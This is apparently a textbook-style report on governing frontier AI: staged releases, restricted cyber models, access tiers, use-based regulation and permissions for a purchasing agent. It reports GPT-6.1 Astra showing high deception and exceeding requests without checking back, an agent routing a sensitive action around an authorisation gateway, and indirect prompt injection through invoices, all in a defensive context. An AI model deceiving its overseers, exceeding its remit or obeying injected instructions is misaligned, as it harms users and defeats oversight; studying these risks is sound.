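A developer's staff may use a model for weeks before its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore divides a model's life into research, staff use and release. Each move to a wider stage requires a review of both the model and its safeguards. The table follows the summary in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

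| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on | What it tests before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | Whether the model evades restrictions, how it behaves in replays of staff coding sessions, how easily people can monitor it |
| Staff use | On employees' real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Trained behaviour, classifiers and monitoring | More behaviour and safety tests, automated attacks, alarms raised during staff use, and outside tests for the most capable models |
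| Release | With the public and other organisations | Trained behaviour, classifiers and investigation afterwards | Checks continue while the model is in use |

OpenAI says that in the research stage it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Employees cannot use the model for real work if it is tightly isolated, so once they start using it, the company has to depend more on how the model behaves. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, because the model's actions can now affect the systems on which the company builds everything else. A legal duty that began only at public release would come too late to cover the decision to let employees use the model.

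Staff use also tests a system, but failures can have real consequences. In 2026 OpenAI gave some employees access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, and saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the known failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. The replay is weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure.

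A review before release led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what someone had asked of it without checking back for instructions. An ability test would not have found these faults, because both concern behaviour and a more capable model is not necessarily more honest about what it has done.

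The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch because of its own tests. It is weaker evidence that the tests are adequate, since nobody outside the company can count the faults they missed. The decision delayed the series but did not end it. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A developer that refuses to release a model to the public must also decide whether staff may go on using it, which carries separate risks.

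The people who could have decided differently also work for OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The decision depends heavily on the staff who prepare the evidence. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. An outsider with only the published framework could not tell which account was right, because the written procedure would be the same whether the team was large or depleted.

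Finally, the reviewers should list the events that would reopen the decision. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports for its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk. The furniture maker's list might include a new version of the rented model, a new tool such as one for adding suppliers, a higher limit on payments, and any forged invoice that gets through. A new model version is easy to overlook because the developer can change the model without anyone at the furniture maker touching the agent.

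### What a test of the model can miss

The furniture maker's developer may have tested its model thoroughly and still know little about the purchasing agent. Goemans and colleagues distinguish three kinds of "non-model gains", their term for improvements that don't come from training the underlying model.

The first, inference gain, comes from using more computing power when a model is run. The model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and combine the results. With a new technique of this kind, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A developer that tests a model on a modest budget may therefore underestimate what a user with a larger budget can do with it. A filter on the best commercial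 models also won't stop an attacker who can get the same result from a free one.

Systems gain comes from added software, tools and instructions, or from several agents working together. Big Sleep, the flaw-finding agent described earlier, is a benign example. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it for cyber espionage. Building such a system takes some skill but costs far less than training a model, and anyone can copy the design once it is known.

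Asset gain comes from data or equipment that the developer doesn't have. For example, a government could hypothetically combine a model with its secret list of unrepaired software flaws, or with unpublished data on dangerous pathogens. Goemans and colleagues say such gains are very hard to estimate because the assets are secret. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as using a thousand times more training computation would have. Few actors hold such assets, so the developer's inability to test with them matters mostly for governments and their contractors.

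The gains often come together. For example, an agent that attacks computer networks may need both good tools to find a weakness and a lot of computing power to try thousands of ways in. Goemans and colleagues expect further problems from models that control robots, models that keep learning after release, and the interaction of many systems. A model that keeps learning would be especially hard to review, because the model in use would no longer be the one that passed review.

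One objection is that Big Sleep and similar demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the base model still limits what a system can do and remains the right thing to test. Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the highest ability stays at the frontier, the ability available to ordinary users keeps rising, so more people can do something dangerous.

They largely concede the point about the limit and ask instead how many people can reach a given level. Which question matters depends on the harm. If an attack needs the very best model, testing that model and controlling access to it remain a good defence. If last year's best model was already enough, a small open-weight model with good tools may soon be enough too, and a clean test result for the newest commercial model is little reassurance.

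Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had taken a more radical position in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which someone will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send e-mails that trick people into giving up money or passwords. A model that writes a persuasive e-mail lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief, because the harm lies in the link or the attachment. If the model refuses all such requests, honest users lose a useful service, but if it accepts them, it also helps thieves. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in the filters that scan incoming mail.

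The forged timber invoice fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. "Please note our new bank details" is harmless when the supplier writes it, and no test of a model could classify the sentence correctly without information about who sent it. The argument is less persuasive about faults such as those in GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that deceives its users can do so in a bank, a hospital or a furniture factory, and its developer can detect and reduce that tendency once for all of them. They are right that such a test can't certify every use as safe, but it can give a good reason not to use a model in any of these places.

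### Who may block or withdraw a system

The furniture maker can switch off its agent, and a developer can withhold a model or withdraw one that runs on its own computers. American policy on whether the government can overrule these decisions changed several times in 2026.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to submit models to the government before release. The agencies were also to develop classified tests of models' cyberattack abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the government would have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer released it to other trusted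 partners. Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days.

Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) instead counts the 30 days back from public release. The difference matters to a developer planning a launch because the public may wait much longer than 30 days if the government's 30 days come before the partners' early access.

Both law firms agree that the order creates no licensing requirement, and Crowell & Moring add that it gives the government no power to stop a launch. But A&O Shearman doubt that the arrangement is voluntary in practice, because a company that declines may attract scrutiny and damage its reputation. The review could still measure part of the asset gain that a developer's own tests miss, because a security agency can test a model together with secret knowledge of software flaws.

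Officials also intervened by other means that month. The government's order restricting foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, identified in press reports as Claude Mythos and Fable 5, was reportedly an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. American export rules can treat giving a technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which would explain why the restriction was based on nationality. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to begin with a restricted preview of GPT-5.6. Neither intervention used the voluntary review, so a developer that had read only the executive order would have misjudged the government's power over a release.

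Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. This power is least useful for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published Anthropic's confidential proposal for a bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said that the wording on this was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before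 Congress.

A court would give a developer a published standard and a chance to answer the evidence, which the June interventions did not. But the standard requires harm to be "imminent", and the government might be unable to show this when a test reveals a dangerous ability long before anyone plans to use it. Deception like GPT-6.1 Astra's would probably not meet the standard either, so the decision to withhold such a model would remain with its developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal would let officials halt an activity for 72 hours before going to court. If the officials were wrong, the developer would lose three days. Under Anthropic's bill, the model could stay in use while the judge considered the evidence, so the public would bear the risk in the meantime if the government was right.

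## Limiting who may use a system and for what

A developer can start by giving a few organisations access to a model, or let everyone use it but reserve some abilities for people whose identity and work the developer has checked. Lawmakers can also restrict what people do with a model without restricting the model itself.

### From the developer's own staff to open weights

The table shows the usual stages of release, from the narrowest to the widest.

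| Who has access | Example | What the developer can see | What it can still change | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | A new model under test | All the use it logs | The model, its safeguards and the list of users | All access |
| Selected partners | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Requests and answers, within the limits of its contracts | The same | A partner's access |
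| Verified users | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, May 2026 | The same, plus who the user is | The model, and the safeguards for each group of users | A user's extra abilities, or the whole account |
| The public | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Requests and answers, but often little about who sent them | The model and its safeguards | An account, or the whole service |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Nothing that happens on other people's computers | Only later versions | Only access to its own online service |

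Unless the developer publishes the weights, the model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users only send requests and receive answers. The developer can therefore add a filter overnight, close an account or withdraw a model from everyone, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026. Closing an account stops further requests, but the customer keeps any working attack program they have already obtained.

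What the developer can see depends partly on contracts and on whose computers run the model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic to those two Anthropic models. Some organisations are exempt from such storage. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Anthropic's models, does not yet support human review of requests that automatic filters flag. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, this keeps most organisations from using the company's verified access through Bedrock. A designer should therefore ask what the developer can see on each service that offers the model.

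### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. It offered the model to selected defenders so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, alongside more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

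Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that this brought the total to about 200. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the software of most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

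A head start only helps if defenders repair the flaws they find, and Anthropic describes checking, reporting and repairing them as the bottleneck. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 less than two months later. Government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but it was a much weaker attacker than the best models. TechInformed reports that in 41 tasks on a component of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest models in the comparison did so in 20 on average. The restriction probably gave defenders some extra time.

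Anthropic limited Mythos to chosen partners, but a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They reportedly went on using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's computer systems. One careless firm that handles a model can defeat the restrictions on its release, so an inspector should ask for a list of suppliers as well as partners.

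Selective access also gives a private company power over its customers' competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. AI companies now help to decide which defenders get the best tools, and because they also sell those tools, their commercial interests may influence whom they admit. A small water company outside the programme still benefits when a partner repairs software they both use, but it gets no help with programs its own staff wrote and has no obvious way to appeal against its exclusion.

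On 9 June, less than three months after restricting Mythos, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Forrester notes that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 differs in having filters that divert some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that this happened in under 5% of sessions and that its tests had found no universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on any request. An attacker who found one would have access to much of the capability that Anthropic withheld from the public in April.

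A week before the release, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It added that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. The company seems to have given up some precision with Fable 5, since Axios reports that the filters were deliberately cautious and would divert some legitimate security work. The people who do that work then need another way to use the model.

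### Verified access for security work

OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes how OpenAI later added further tiers for people willing to prove that they were cybersecurity defenders.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the tiers respond to a request for a program that exploits a published flaw in common web software. For ordinary users, GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a tool that only looks for the flaw. For a verified defender, the same model writes the attack and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but declines if the defender then asks it to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, builds the tool for the live attack and tests it locally.

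OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. The access tiers therefore limited which requests the model would accept more than they limited access to greater ability. This had changed by November, when the company introduced GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that it outperforms the general GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. Researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new.

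OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply for it. The Red tier covers simulated attacks and is generally open only to organisations, which need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says that buying its products does not guarantee access and that customers may not resell access. Access has narrowed as models have improved. Blue users meet fewer refusals from GPT-5.5 and some later models, but with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra they face the same safeguards as everyone else. Google's similar programme, Fairwind, lets vetted defenders use Gemini 4 Argon without the usual cybersecurity restrictions.

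Since October, Anthropic has offered verified users three tiers, each with its own conditions.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and payments between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
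| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer | None |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must give evidence of the company's security programme and the team's skills, and attest to measures such as background checks. If an organisation exceeds the limit on users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose the extra access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data, and can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

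### What an identity check cannot show

These checks establish who is asking, but not what the person intends. A request to break into a website reads the same whether the owner hired the tester or the tester plans to rob the owner. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems a user is targeting and whether the work is authorised. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But this confirmation comes from the applicant, and even an honest applicant may later have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

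The risk also grows with the number of approved users. Suppose one approved organisation in 10,000 contains somebody who would misuse the model. Among 200 organisations, the chance of having at least one such person is about 2%. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individual defenders will eventually need the most advanced tools. Among 200,000 organisations, about 20 would contain somebody who would misuse the model. Screening applicants carefully may be enough for a small programme, but a large one also has to monitor what its members do.

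A provider can also give users a model's results without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users can receive only a specific output, such as a repair for a flaw. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs, which a person must approve. The customer cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. This reduces the need to judge intent, but an attacker could still use the list of flaws to choose targets. The provider therefore has to know that the code belongs to the customer, which is difficult with open-source software because anyone can copy it.

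None of these measures would have prevented the furniture maker's €48,000 loss. The forger only had to e-mail a false invoice, and never used the furniture maker's model or needed an account with its developer. Limits on access work against harmful users, but the furniture maker was an honest user whose system received a harmful message.

### Copying through outputs

A competitor can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy may be weaker than the original, but it is not covered by filters that run on the original developer's computers.

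Copying a model by training on its answers, known as distillation, is hard to spot because each question can look ordinary. A competitor that wants a million answers could use 1,000 accounts, each asking about 33 questions a day for a month, which a busy programmer might also do. Anthropic uses filters to detect such attempts, and AI News reports that Fable 5 routes certain distillation requests to the older Opus 4.8. This lowers the quality of the answers a copier receives if the filter recognises the request.

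Governments are already disputing the problem. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Limiting who can query the best models would protect the American lead for longer if the official is right than if Chinese developers are improving mostly through their own research.

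### What survives a download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, identity checks and account closures have no effect on the copies. Forkast (2026) points out that people can strip Kimi K3 of its remaining safeguards and run it on computers with no connection to the internet. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer cannot observe a breach. Open weights do have an advantage over selective access, because a small water company can use them without persuading a developer that it is important enough to be given access.

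Before anyone downloads a model, its developer can still influence what it can do. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company left cyberattack material out of the training data, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the decision came amid fears that increasingly autonomous AI could make hacking much more common. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

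This measure still works after the model is downloaded because it changes the weights themselves. A user can leave out an external filter, but would have to train the model further to give it knowledge it never acquired. The measure cut the model's test score from 90.5% to 81%, a real reduction but a small one compared with the progress between versions, since the earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33%. Even with the reduction, Moonshot gave the public a model far better at hacking than the one available from it three months before.

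Someone with attack material and enough computing power could also train the ability back in. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, a capable attacker could start from either set of published weights. Leaving attack material out of the training data is therefore more useful against people who can run a model but not retrain it. It also makes the model less useful to honest defenders, and Moonshot cannot restore the missing ability in the downloaded version for verified users only.

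A developer that intends to publish weights should test the finished model with all its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. If that version is too dangerous to give to an anonymous user, adding a filter does not justify publishing the weights.

### The case for rules on uses

Unlike these limits, a use-based rule does not depend on the developer, so it can also cover a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

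*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that the law should govern how people use AI rather than how developers build it. Perault points out that someone who injures another person with a hammer is liable, though no special law dictates how to make hammers. Laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair business practices also contain no exception for AI. Perault thinks that prosecutors may need technical training and agencies may need to share information, but that neither requires a law on how to build a model. Under this approach, researchers would stay free to experiment, as they were with the internet's basic protocols, and start-ups would not need dozens of lawyers. Andreessen Horowitz invests in such start-ups and would gain from lighter rules, but this does not make the argument wrong.

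*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) observes that the same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. The stories may be unsuitable for children, the documents may contain made-up information or reveal a client's secrets, and the code may have security flaws. If lawmakers wrote one rule for all three, they would have to ignore these specific risks and rely on technical facts such as the amount of training computation, which would make the rule "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

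Specific uses are also easier to test than general-purpose models. A tool that predicts which borrowers will repay has a defined task, so an evaluator can compare its predictions with what borrowers did, and others can repeat the comparison. A general-purpose model has no single task, and its score on a general reasoning test may be a poor guide to how it will treat loan applications. Wang and colleagues would therefore regulate uses and their effects, and consider everything around a use that could limit the harm. Unlike Perault, they expect general-purpose AI to need some new policies of its own.

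The argument is strong for the hiring tool that invited fewer women to interview, because discrimination was already illegal and the harm appears in the employers' results. It is weaker for the false invoice, because fraud was already a crime and that did not stop the forger. It is weaker still for an attack that kills hospital patients, because prosecuting the attacker later cannot undo the deaths.

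The comparison with a hammer also assumes that users can judge their tools. A carpenter can see a cracked handle, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users generally cannot detect dangerous properties that a model acquired in training. A bank could test a model on 10,000 loan applications and learn nothing about whether it would deceive staff who tried to replace it. A rule that made the bank responsible for this fault would give it a duty it could not carry out.

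Legislators also have to predict which uses will matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that generalists with little time can do this for a technology that may open up new kinds of business. This is a good reason not to depend on use-based rules alone, but lawmakers can foresee some uses, such as rejecting job and loan applicants, because people have been making those decisions for centuries.

### How a rule on uses can spread

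Use-based rules can be burdensome, as the Texas bill HB 1709 showed. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for the AI it covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this might be reasonable when an insurer lets AI decide claims. They object to the bill's broad definition of a decision, which also included the small choices leading up to the final one.

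This is why advertising a job on social media might have required both documents. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the same could apply to an employer who used a language model to help write the job description. They describe the advertiser as a small business, but by their own account the bill exempted small businesses from the duties on users, so the example works better for a large employer. A court might have rejected such a broad reading, but employers would have had to decide what to do before any court ruled.

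To write the documents, employers would have had to answer technical questions about their AI systems that even researchers might struggle with. Some would have avoided AI altogether, and others would have left the choice of tools to senior managers. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this harmful because, as the researcher Jeffrey Ding has argued, much of the benefit of a general-purpose technology comes from many people experimenting with it in their own work.

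This criticism applies to some use-based proposals more than others. Perault mainly proposes enforcing existing law, which punishes an employer for discriminating but does not require an assessment of every advertisement. HB 1709 was instead meant to prevent discrimination through paperwork. A preventive rule could avoid much of the problem by covering only systems that make or largely determine the final decision, and by having the supplier answer the technical questions.

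### A narrow ban and a broad set of duties

The European Union has adopted both a narrow and a broad rule on how AI may be used, and has found the narrow one much easier to put into effect. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn pictures of real people into nude ones (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It came from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July, so companies had about four months to comply.

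The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and education will start on 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as toys, will follow on 2 August 2028.

The two rules require very different things of a company. An app that digitally undresses people without their consent has no legitimate use that a regulator must protect, so the law can forbid it, and an official can check an app with a few test pictures. Hiring is legitimate but must be done fairly, so the supplier of a hiring tool must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Companies need detailed standards to judge how much is enough to meet each of these duties.

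The broad rule is also closer to HB 1709 than it may seem. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses expressly includes systems intended to place targeted job advertisements. But most of the duties fall on the system's provider. The Act requires an assessment of the effects on people's rights only from certain deployers, mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers. An ordinary employer who advertised a job on a social network would not have to write one.

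Both rules leave gaps. A ban on nudification apps is easy to apply to an app that advertises this function, but harder to apply to a general image editor that some users misuse for the same purpose. The high-risk list does not include paying suppliers, so it does not cover the furniture maker's agent. Applicants who are turned down for a job because of a biased tool before December 2027 can still rely on existing discrimination law, as Perault would recommend, though they may never learn that the tool was biased.

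The choice between banning a use and setting conditions on it depends on whether the use has a legitimate form. A ban on a use with no legitimate form can be short and start quickly. Otherwise, the rule must describe acceptable practice, which takes longer and leaves people without the new protection in the meantime.

### Limiting the conditions of use

A regulator can also restrict where or when a system operates, without limiting who uses it or for what. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions, and it then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's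 *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

The state could impose such a narrow restriction because driverless cars need its permission to operate and because a freeway has a clear boundary. The car's map shows whether it is on a freeway, and any police officer can see this too. The restriction also matched the evidence, since the cars had failed to handle a particular kind of road closure, not driving in general.

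Even a precise limit may make some people less safe, because some passengers who can no longer take a driverless car on the freeway will ride with a human driver instead. Waymo examined more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. But that figure covers all of Waymo's driving, so it doesn't measure how the cars compare with human drivers when police have closed a freeway.

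Few uses of a general-purpose model have such a clear boundary. A rule against using a model for "hacking" would require someone to decide whether each request was an attack or a test, and filters like those on Fable 5 get some of these decisions wrong. A regulator can come closer to the freeway rule by choosing a condition that software can check, such as the hours when a system may run or the country where it may operate. It can also lift such a restriction without reviewing the system's other permissions. California could reopen the freeways once Waymo had shown that its cars recognised a closure, without reconsidering whether they should drive in cities.

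## Setting what an AI agent may reach

The company that runs an AI agent can also limit what it does through permissions, which software checks. Each permission lets the agent read, change or send a specific thing. Unlike rules taught to a model in training, permissions still hold when the model misbehaves.

### Granting access and taking it back

The furniture maker's staff would set up the purchasing agent's permissions in this order:

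1. They give the agent an identity of its own, so that the bank and the company's logs can distinguish it from the employees it works for.
2. They record on whose behalf it acts. The purchasing manager passes on part of their own authority, which is known as delegation, and cannot pass on more than they have.
3. They list what the task needs, which here is reading the invoice mailbox, reading the orders and paying suppliers. Granting only these permissions is the principle of least privilege.
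4. They issue a credential, a piece of data such as a key or token that the agent presents to prove who it is or what it may do. This one works only for the listed actions and soon expires.
5. They set the software to refuse everything else. With this default refusal, nobody has to predict every bad action, because an action that is not on the list fails.
6. They run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment from which it can reach only the services it needs.
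7. They cancel the credential and the permissions when the task ends, so that nobody can use them later.

The list in the third step takes the most work. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Their example is a finance agent that does much the same work as the furniture maker's and connects to accounting software, a bank, a document store and e-mail. The company needs to set a limit at each connection. Nannini and colleagues also want these limits outside the model, where a misled model cannot change them.

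A credential can be very narrow. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a new credential for each approved action. In its banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds, covers one payment, and is available only to an agent that already has permission to check the balance. An agent can delegate its permission to a second agent, but the second agent can't get more uses or a later expiry time than the first. These checks take less than a thousandth of a second, so speed is no reason to leave them out.

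The sandbox matters because an agent may have another way to do the same thing. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts a gateway between agents and their tools to check every request. When the agents' built-in tools were left on, the model used those for the sensitive action, and the gateway never received a request. An agent can also get around the list through a network connection left open by mistake. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep the passwords and keys on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses it cannot log in. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) moves the barrier into the core of the operating system, which connects the agent's compartment only to the functions its task needs.

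### When the agent borrows a person's login

Many people skip all of this and give the agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this common and warns that it destroys accountability.

Suppose the purchasing manager can add suppliers, approve payments of €50,000 and read personnel files. An agent with the manager's login can do all three, although its task requires none of them. The bank can't apply a stricter limit to the agent because it can't tell the agent from the manager. The logs show the manager's name beside every payment, including the agent's, and the company can't cut off the agent without changing the manager's password. An agent that runs under an employee's account on a laptop causes much the same problems, even if nobody entered a password for it.

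Long-lived keys are a related weakness. A company may give its agent a fixed key to a supplier's ordering system, which is quick to set up. But such a key doesn't prove who is using it, and NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Anyone who finds the key can place orders until somebody cancels it.

Banks already face this problem with their customers' agents. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) reports that in October large financial institutions found personal AI agents operating inside online accounts. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive said the bank would not let in unvetted outside agents, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that customers had shared their data willingly. Both can be right, because a customer may have agreed only to let an agent look at a balance, but the login also lets it move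 money. A separate credential for reading balances would let the bank enforce what the customer had agreed to. NIST says work on credentials for consumers' agents is at an early stage.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An agent with its own narrow credential can still use it for the wrong purpose. A language model receives both its user's request and the documents it reads as text, and it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page, an e-mail or an invoice, which is known as indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent uses its own valid permission on the attacker's behalf.

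Models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 models, ran each attack five times, and counted a model as failing if it attempted the dangerous action in any run. The 14 models that completed all eight tests refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The most expensive model refused only half. A company can choose a more resistant model, but it would be unwise to rely on that choice to protect its bank account.

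Least privilege limits what a hidden instruction can achieve. If an invoice contains an instruction to forward the company's price lists to a stranger, the purchasing agent can't follow it unless it can send e-mail. Vogel argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically include permission to send messages from it.

This doesn't help when the attacker wants an action the task does need, such as a payment, so AGENTCAP also checks where the important details came from. The furniture maker could mark its supplier records as trusted and incoming e-mail as untrusted. The agent could then pay into an account whose number is in the supplier records, even if the invoice repeats it, but not one whose number appears only in an e-mail. The forged timber invoice would fail this check, and so would a genuine notice of a new account until an employee had updated the records.

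### The most the furniture maker can lose

Permissions also make it possible to calculate a worst case without knowing anything about the model. Suppose the bank lets the agent pay up to €500 at a time, only to payees already on file, and no more than €5,000 a day. The company's staff compare payments with deliveries often enough to notice a fault and stop the agent within three days. The greatest loss is then

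€5,000 a day × 3 days = €15,000

This is true whether the model makes an honest mistake, follows a hidden instruction or deliberately tries to pay out as much as it can. Neither the €500 limit nor the list of payees changes the total. The limit sends larger invoices to a person and forces a thief to make at least ten payments to use up a day's allowance. The list restricts who can receive the money, and a supplier the company knows is easier to pursue than a stranger.

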